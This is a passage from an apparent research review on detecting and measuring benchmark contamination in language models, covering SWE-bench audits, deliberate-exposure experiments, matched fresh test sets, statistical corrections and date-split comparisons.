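Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. It averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. A detector based on average log-probability separated the seen questions from the unseen ones with an AUC of 75.5%.

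The researchers then trained the model on clean problems with reinforcement learning. Their method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the successful ones more likely. The detector's AUC fell to 61.3% and approached 50% with longer training. Most of the benefit of the contamination remained. The contaminated model now scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

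The model kept most of its advantage, so it had not simply forgotten the questions. Wang and colleagues trace the effect mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single answer can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC fell by only 2.2 points. Their analysis suggests that clipped training raises the model's confidence faster on unseen questions than on seen ones, which closes the gap that detectors measure.

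In a second experiment, they took models that could already reason well and contaminated them in a final training step. The average score of one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Most detectors now did little better than guessing, because the model had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark. As with the MuSR puzzles, a detector that compares seen and unseen problems from one benchmark cannot detect an advantage that extends to both.

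Some of the benchmarks in these experiments have only 30 or 40 questions, so their individual results are noisy. The averages are more reliable, and reinforcement learning lowered the AUC of every likelihood-based detector tested.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that it had helped to create. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The evidence came from an elaborate completion probe. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, as follows:

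1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different instructions, questions and opening words for the other model's reply, to get that model to reveal details of the task.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared.
4. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the information away.
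5. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of the description, and produced the exact condition that the developers of Django, a web framework, had added to their login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy package, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier, and reproduced details of the description and the whole fix, including the line numbers.

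These examples vary in strength. Gemini's reply is very hard to explain unless the model had trained on the task or on the change itself. GPT-5.2's fix was two lines long, and the prompt already described half of what it had to do, so a good programmer might have guessed the rest. The lines that Claude quoted were in Astropy's public code before the fix removed them, so Claude could have learned them from an older version without seeing the benchmark or the solution.

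A model's recall of some tasks does not show how much contamination has raised its score on the whole benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the solution and 15 turns to prompt the model, whereas a model taking the test gets no such prompting. Braun also cites earlier work showing that models can memorise test items without answering them any better.

OpenAI also found evidence of exposure in the test itself, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter at about version 4.1. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. But some may have been lucky guesses, and exposure may also have helped with easier tasks, so a reliable estimate of its effect would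 require comparing this score with the model's score on new tasks.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score no more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

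Training exposure and flawed tests make each other worse. When a test requires an unstated function name, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while one that writes a different but equally good solution fails. Exposure therefore helps most on the tasks with the worst tests. An evaluator checking whether exposure affected a score could start with those tasks.

### What happened to the recommended replacement

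OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One set of tests required a wrong answer, because the builders had copied it from a buggy version of the project.

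OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates to July 8, 2026. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

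The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. At least ten points of the best score must therefore have come from broken tasks. A model can pass some of these with an incomplete fix. To pass others, it has to guess unstated details, remember the original solution, or find it in the project history, which Gupta and colleagues showed was still available in the official containers.

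## What deliberate exposure does to a score

An evaluator who can prove that a model saw some of the test problems still doesn't know how many points they added to its score. If a share c of the problems is exposed, and exposure raises accuracy on them by g, the score rises by c × g. Suppose 100 of 500 problems are exposed, and the model solves 85% of those 100 instead of the 60% it would have solved without exposure. Then c is 0.2, g is 25 points, and the score rises by 5 points.

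Exposure can raise a model's score only on problems it would otherwise have failed. A model that would have solved 60% of the exposed problems anyway can therefore gain at most 40 points on them, and one that would have solved 95% can gain at most 5.

The formula also assumes that exposure to some problems does not help with the rest. If exposure raises accuracy on the unexposed problems by s, the inflation is c × g + (1 − c) × s. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR puzzles, s was about as large as g, so counting only the gain on the exposed half would have missed about half of the inflation.

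Searching the training data gives an estimate of c, but g is harder to find. Estimating g requires the same model's results on the same problems with and without exposure, and a released model gives only one of the two. To get both, researchers deliberately add test problems to the training data.

### Answers that a model can only remember

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 families of small programming tasks that no model could solve by reasoning. In each task, the model completes a database query or a Python function by choosing one of four values. The task includes a code name, and the right value can be determined only by looking up that name in a private list.

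For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One trained on the answers to half the families and the other on the answers to the rest. Each family was exposed for one adapter and new to the other, so the exposed tasks could not have been easier than the clean ones. Every answer appeared in training 32 times in each of two formats.

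Singh then tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on three versions of every task: the original, a paraphrase, and one with new names for the data fields. Each model answered each version 16 times with each adapter and 16 times without one, for a total of 589,824 answers.

| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain in points | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
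| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four values, so any gain from exposure must come from memory. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't recall an answer, these gains mean that it recalled only 4% to 14% of the answers, even though it had trained on each one 64 times.

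The gains are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks because they start from a chance-level baseline, whereas a model can solve many ordinary problems without having seen them. Recalling 14% of the answers adds 10.7 points if the model would otherwise guess, but only 2.8 points if it would already solve 80% of the problems. However, an ordinary answer follows from its question, so it may be easier to remember than an arbitrary link between a code name and a value.

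The size of the gains also depends on settings Singh chose. The adapters ran at reduced strength, with scale factors from 0.28 to 0.44, and Gemma answered the SQL tasks at a much higher sampling temperature than the other combinations used. The table therefore can't show whether model size explains why Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the reported margins of error leave out the variation between training runs.

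### Whether rewording removes the gain

The gains in LeakScale persisted after paraphrasing, but the code name stayed the same in every version. One of the two training formats contained only the code name and the four values, so a model could produce the answer from the code name alone. An ordinary problem has no such label, and a model may recall its answer mainly from the wording.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) fine-tuned four models from different families on 100 GSM8K problems in their published wording, and repeated the training with four random seeds. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with problems that were not leaked. On paraphrases the models had never seen, with the same numbers and answers, it rose by 19 points.

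Comparing the two wordings would therefore have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that 76% of the effect carries over to paraphrases, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. If a model's score doesn't drop when a benchmark is rewritten, that shows only that the model does not depend on the exact wording.

Their smaller experiments suggest that the benefit can also spread to other problems. They trained two models, each with at most half a billion parameters, on the original wording of 60 out of 120 arithmetic problems. The advantage of the original wording over new wordings grew by 2.0 points in one model and 4.3 in the other, although the second figure could be chance. The advantage was about as large on the 60 problems they left out of training as on the 60 they included.

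Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a larger drop on paraphrases. They analysed 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned with known amounts of contamination. Leaking the test set widened the gap between scores on original and paraphrased problems by 18.7 points, while training only on the benchmark's legitimate training portion barely changed it. They corrected for the gap in a clean model, a step needed because a paraphrase can be harder than the original. Opoku and Banahene reported that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of the HellaSwag benchmark than on the original problems.

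Xiao and Cheng also found that correcting for the paraphrase gap hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models. But if most of the benefit of exposure remains when questions are reworded, the corrected scores still include most of it.

### Copies, temperature and solution length

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by giving the right option only slightly more probability than the others, but it may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens to benefit from a memorised solution in mathematics. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied the mathematical case using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch and planted between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions in the training text, keeping the total amount of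 text the same for each model size.

With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the clean baseline. At about 100 copies, scores jumped, and larger models gained more from any given number of copies. One hundred copies is a very large amount of exposure. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

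When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the reported scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, regardless of the number of copies. This seems to contradict the GSM8K experiment, where most of the gain survived rewording. The two results most likely differ because these tiny models could do almost no mathematics. They could reproduce a solution when given the exact text that preceded it in training, but could not recognise the same problem in other words. A more capable model probably can recognise a reworded problem, so this result offers little assurance about the models people use today.

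A single copy made the reference solutions much more probable but did not affect the score. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the solutions better than a clean model of any size should, according to the trend that the researchers fitted. The likelihood tests described earlier can therefore detect exposure that did not raise the share of correct answers.

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the likeliest one. Raising the temperature from zero to one halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell to the level of clean models. High temperature, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a "truth serum", is not a safe way to correct a score, because their clean models had almost no ability to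 lose, whereas a capable model may also make more reasoning mistakes at a high temperature.

Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can send the model off course. If each token has a 99.9% chance of matching the memorised text, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 90% of the time, a 400-token solution 67% of the time, and the longest solution in MATH, with 1,949 tokens, 14% of the time. In practice the chance of a match usually rises as the solution goes on, because the model has more text to recognise. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, as

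L(t) = E + A·t^(−α).

The chance of reciting T tokens is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is instead above 1, the sum levels off and the model can recite a solution of almost any length. A higher temperature in effect divides α, so a model with an α of 0.9 could recite long solutions at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 1.

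In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from zero to one reduced accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens. On problems with 400-token solutions, almost no correct answers remained.

Further training can weaken a model's memory of test solutions even when it teaches the subject. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This made the test solutions more probable for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but less probable for those that had trained on more. The contaminated models were still learning, since their predictions usually improved on test problems with changed numbers, but they forgot the memorised solutions faster than they gained from practice.

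The project also found a grading fault in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program. The program marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as correct, so even a model that had memorised them all would have scored about 70%. Its developers corrected the fault in 2025. Any evaluator can easily check for this kind of fault by running the reference answers through the grader.

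### Larger models and partial leaks

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, worked at a larger scale, training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first removed the roughly 10% of examples in their translation tests that were already in the models' training data. They then continued training from the same partly trained model in two separate runs, one with the test examples mixed in and one without.

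BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the training data contained each test sentence with its translation, in the same format as the test, the BLEU score rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the effect was 2.5 times as large in the larger model.

Training on test examples can also make a model better at translation, so part of the gain could have been real. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues measured the gain on the following year's tests, which they had kept out of training. The gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked tests.

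Leaking only the original sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. Leaking both, but in separate places in the data, raised scores more than leaking the translations alone and less than leaking matched pairs. The larger model benefited more from these separated leaks, which a contamination search limited to complete question-and-answer pairs would miss.

Exposure helped only when the model had some ability in the language. For Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the other training data, even 100 copies of the test raised the score by less than one BLEU point. Among the languages the models knew, exposure helped more with translation out of English, where the clean scores were lower, than into English. A weak model may be unable to benefit from exposure and a strong one has less room to improve, so the effect does not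 simply grow or shrink with ability.

### How further training wears exposure away

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated some questions more often than others and held out 10,000. They measured training in multiples of "Chinchilla", a rule of thumb that calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives accuracy after one Chinchilla of training.

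| Parameters | Not exposed | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 to 16 points, whereas ten copies had barely helped the models that had to write out solutions to MATH. The largest model gained more than the smallest from four copies. With 144 copies, all the models scored close to 100%, so the smallest gained more because it had started lowest.

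Developers now train models well beyond the Chinchilla amount, which gives a model time to forget. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an advantage of 18 points when it was trained on twice that amount, but the advantage was too small to detect at 15 times. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions only in one early stretch of training. After training on about five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on those it had never seen.

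The text had to be new, because when they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model never completely lost its advantage on the planted questions. The advantage was largest for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. Kocyigit and colleagues found the same with translation. A concentrated early leak raised the German–English score to about 70, but the score fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Exposure spread through the rest of training generally left a larger final gain. Copies of a real benchmark are likely to be spread out like this, because developers shuffle their data.

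The effect also faded quickly in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of its remaining training. The effect was no longer detectable on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step, causes part of this forgetting. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of every earlier update by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues used the formula as a cautious estimate for training runs too large for them to repeat. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data,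 and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

These results are less reassuring for exposure late in training. The test questions in the Soofi S and Olmo 3 data were in later training stages, which left the models less time to forget them. Reinforcement learning after a leak may not remove much of the advantage either. In the experiment on reasoning models by Wang, Li and colleagues, most of the advantage from deliberate exposure remained afterward. Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies of multiple-choice questions, and did not test whether models forget a paraphrased problem or a learned method as quickly.

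### Training on the test task

A score can rise from preparation for a benchmark even when c is zero. Developers often add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". The paper does not treat the practice as misconduct, but the practice makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of it than others.

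They compared 56 base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To separate newer models from older ones that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c₀) + θN,

where r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, c₀ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others. The newer models' lead, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

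The researchers then gave every model the same preparation, fine-tuning it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and on about 600,000 mathematics exercises before GSM8K. Both leads shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones much less.

The extra training also brought the Qwen 1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia model families onto almost the same trend. Before it, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at any given amount of computation, and all the Pythia models scored close to chance. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the rise in the best scores at each level of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

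There is good evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with the multiple-choice format, not from memorised questions. They had no significant lead on ARC's school science questions or on HellaSwag when the researchers scored models by which answer they gave the highest probability as a continuation. When the options were listed with letters, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Scoring MMLU by continuation probability reduced their lead there to 0.8 points.

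The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics exercises teach mathematics as well as the test format, so training on them may have removed a real difference in skill between older and newer models. Among older models alone, the same kind of fine-tuning produced a similar lead over untreated models (22.3 points), and further training of both groups removed it. Task training could therefore explain the newer models' lead, but other factors may also have contributed.

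Equal preparation is most useful for comparing base models that a team plans to fine-tune. Someone who will use a model without fine-tuning it benefits from whatever preparation its developer gave it, and should compare the models as released on new problems from their own work. The method also requires permission to fine-tune every model in the comparison.

### Why no single correction factor follows

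If a tenth of a benchmark is exposed and the other problems are unaffected, the experiments above imply very different corrections.

| Experiment | Gain on exposed problems, in points | Inflation if a tenth is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues: written solutions, up to 10 copies | About 0 | About 0 |
| Singh: Mistral 7B on SQL | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Bordt and colleagues: 1.6 billion parameters, 4 copies | 15.6 | 1.6 |
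| Opoku and Banahene: fine-tuning on GSM8K | 25 | 2.5 |
| Bordt and colleagues: 124 million parameters, 144 copies | 54.2 | 5.4 |
| Bordt and colleagues: 144 copies early on, then much new text | None detectable | About 0 |

The size of the effect depends on how often the model was trained on each problem, how much new text it was trained on afterwards, the model's size, how much of the answer it has to reproduce, and how well it would have scored without the exposure. An outsider can measure the length of the answers but usually has to guess the rest. Even the developer, who knows how many copies were in the data, cannot determine g from that number.

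Subtracting the same number of points from every model's score would also leave the ranking unchanged, even though unequal exposure may have distorted it. The correction has to be specific to each model and benchmark.

An evaluator who knows c, the fraction of problems exposed, can at least calculate a range for the model's score on new problems of the same difficulty. If exposure never hurts and does not help with other problems, that score is between (S − c)/(1 − c) and S, where S is the observed score. An observed score of 68% gives a range of 60% to 68% if a fifth of the problems were exposed, and 36% to 68% if half were. If exposure also helps with the rest of the benchmark, the true score may be below the range, and the evaluator can find it only by testing the model on problems from outside the benchmark.

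## Comparing a public benchmark with a fresh counterpart

To check whether a public benchmark overstates a model's ability, an evaluator can build a fresh counterpart of similar problems and score the model on both sets with the same prompt and harness. If the model scores lower on the new problems and a difference in difficulty can't explain the whole gap, its public score is probably inflated. This comparison requires only the model's answers, so it works for closed models too. It can also detect inflation from indirect causes, such as a developer choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, but it cannot distinguish this from inflation caused by exposure to the problems.

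### Matching the new problems to the old ones

GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems built to match GSM8K, shows how much work it takes to match a benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write every problem without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one that took that many. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 problems remained. Language models are worse at arithmetic with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size to those in GSM8K.

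The team then checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems and tried to pick out the one from GSM1k. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

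GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8K, because discarding problems on which two people disagreed removes faulty problems but probably some hard ones as well. If so, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets understates any inflation in its GSM8K score.

Older models are useful because they cannot have seen the benchmark, but they are often too weak to reveal a difference in difficulty. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, compare them to a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests. If one test has secondary-school problems and the other has university problems in their place, the pupil will fail both kinds and get about the same mark on both tests.

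Haimes and colleagues built a counterpart to part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave the older models worked examples and several guesses to bring out more of their ability. They also trained a small classifier to tell old questions from new ones, and it was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People correctly picked the new question out of three in 31.3% of 230 attempts, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. A fourth test compared the questions' embeddings and found no significant difference.

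The comparison left out the questions that TruthfulQA's builders chose because an early GPT-3 model got them wrong. That model is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

Passing such tests shows only that they detected no difference. For Davinci-002, one of the older models, the difficulty comparison had an uncertainty of 8 points, so the new questions could be several points harder and still pass. A set can also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Haimes and colleagues applied the tests to 50 published GSM1k problems, their classifier distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly more often than chance, perhaps only because of the writing style.

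### Calculating the gap

Suppose a model solves 78% of 500 public problems and 70% of 500 new ones. With p₁ and p₂ as the two scores and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of problems, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which is 2.8 points here. The gap of 8 points has a 95% interval of ±5.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. To check whether the new problems are harder, the evaluator runs an older model that predates the benchmark.

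| | Public problems | New problems | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 78% | 70% | 8 ± 5.4 |
| Older model | 52% | 51% | 1 ± 6.2 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 7 ± 8.2 |

The older model's gap estimates the difference in difficulty. Subtracting it leaves 7 points, with an interval from about −1 to +15. Because the interval includes zero, the new problems could be hard enough to explain the whole drop.

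The ±8.2 interval is correct only if the two models' results are independent, but models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. A correlation of 0.3 would narrow the interval to ±6.9, just enough to make the difference significant. Using more reference models would also narrow it, to ±5.8 with ten independent ones that had the same average gap. With only one reference model, the evaluator would need about 1,400 problems in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

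The evaluator needs some reference models about as strong as the one under test, and adding more problems does not remove this need. If the new set is harder only in its most difficult problems, a model that scores 52% may fail those problems in both sets, while one that scores 78% loses points on the new set. However, reference models of similar strength are usually recent and may also have been trained on the benchmark.

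### What the matched sets revealed

Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on GSM1k in 2024, so their results are for older models. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so chance does not explain drops that large. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

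The small gaps among the top models do not show that those models had never seen GSM8K. The best models scored above 95% on it, which left little room for inflation. Zhang, Da and colleagues also point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The company probably did not clean the training data for that model alone, so the model may have been strong enough to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones.

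Models with larger gaps also tended to give the GSM8K test problems a higher probability, which suggests that memorization contributed to the gaps. There were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on the steps of solutions, which may have given it information about GSM8K's solutions without showing it the problems. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems but had almost no gap.

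A large gap also doesn't mean that a model can only recite memorized answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Haimes and colleagues found larger gaps on their new TruthfulQA questions, up to 16 points among 20 models. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. When an earlier study masked wrong answers in TruthfulQA questions, these models restored the exact text 10%, 12% and 15% of the time respectively, so the models that recalled more text lost fewer points. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but recall again appears to be a poor measure of inflation.

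### Correcting for difficulty with many reference models

ConStat, a statistical test from Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, replaces the single older model with a group of about 20. The procedure is:

1. Score all the reference models on the public benchmark and on a comparison set.
2. Sort the scores on each set and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
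3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. It converts a score on the comparison set into the expected score on the public benchmark.
4. Subtract the expected score of the model under test from its actual public score.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and problems to get an interval and a p-value.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the public benchmark, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Because the curve makes this conversion, the two sets don't need to be equally hard.

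The comparison set can contain reworded versions of the public problems, new problems of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat with the first two on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated. With reworded problems, ConStat detected 89% of the cases that rewording should have exposed, and with new problems it detected 98%. Its estimates of the effect of contamination were close to the true effects, measured as the gap between the leaked and unleaked halves of each benchmark. Because all 61 models were contaminated, these detection rates do not measure how often ConStat would flag a clean model.

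New problems also revealed more of the inflation than reworded ones. Among models that reworded problems had identified as contaminated with GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new problems. This agrees with Opoku and Banahene's finding that most of the gain from exposure remains when problems are reworded.

The test showed an excess of 8.3 points for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K and 6.6 points for Llama-3-70B on ARC. It also showed an excess of 36.4 points for Phi-2 on GSM8K when the comparison set was MathQA, another benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that a difference in format caused the Phi-2 result. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required the model to choose an option immediately. An evaluator should therefore interpret an excess cautiously when the two sets differ in more than their problems.

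ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If exposure raised every model's public score by 5 points, the curve would already include those points and the test would detect no inflation. A language model wrote the new problems for these experiments, which probably made them easier for that model than for others.

### Splitting problems by date

Some benchmarks seem to provide a fresh counterpart without extra work. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects dated programming problems, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. As with GPT-4's results on Codeforces, a drop after the cutoff may mean that the model was trained on the older problems or that the newer ones are harder.

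The result can also depend on how the benchmark's builders wrote the questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' cutoffs, but the later papers may have produced easier questions. When the researchers instead removed words from the abstracts of mathematics and physics papers and asked models to fill the gaps, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff, by up to 5.3 points.

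They also had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original wording, but their scores showed no clear decline on the rewritten versions. If the later problems had only been harder, the models should have done worse on the rewritten versions of them too. The models had probably recognised the wording of some earlier problems, although the rewriting could also have changed the problems' difficulty.

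A flat trend is not evidence that a model is clean. In a small experiment with 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data, the researchers estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones, although the model's exposure to the source was the same in both cases.

Date splits can also suggest contamination where there is none. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised an outcome, yet four did significantly better on the earlier questions. Their training data probably contained more information about events close to their cutoffs, which is legitimate to use. This effect is probably weaker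 for self-contained programming problems, where recent news is of little use.

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate legitimate knowledge from leakage, however many questions the evaluator adds. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since memory of outcomes stops there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They also propose taking the model's change in error across the cutoff and subtracting the same change for a control model with an earlier cutoff, which has seen none of the outcomes. This is the difference between gaps described above, and it has the same weakness, because a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes the leakage look larger than it is.

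The two methods recovered leakage that researchers had planted in test models. On current leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five other models, the simple comparison suggested leakage, but the two better methods found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested.

### Changing the numbers in old problems

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which Qiu used to study sample sizes, turns GSM8K problems into templates. A program fills each template with new names and numbers and calculates the answer. A model that has memorised only the original answer will fail the new version.

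A model's score may fall on the fresh problems only because they are harder, or because the model is brittle, meaning that small changes to a problem can make it answer wrongly even if it has never seen the original. A model that has memorised the method for a problem can also apply it to new numbers, so its score may not fall even if it has seen the public benchmark.

The evaluator can measure brittleness by altering fresh problems in the same way. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 72% when she changes the numbers in public problems, and from 73% to 69% when she changes the numbers in fresh ones. About 4 of the 8 points then reflect harder numbers or brittleness, and the other 4 are specific to the public set.

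*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a control matters. In this audit, copies of a model deleted parts of 100 benchmark questions, rewrote them and added noise. Another copy then answered from the combined versions. Many models did better this way than when a single copy had passed on the full question. The researchers interpret this as a sign that scattered clues had triggered recall of memorized benchmark material.

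Other explanations are at least as plausible. Several copies processed each question in the noisy condition but only one in the clean condition, so the model had more chances to work on the problem. With 100 questions, chance can also move a score by several points. Running the same procedure on new questions would show whether the gain depends on exposure.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

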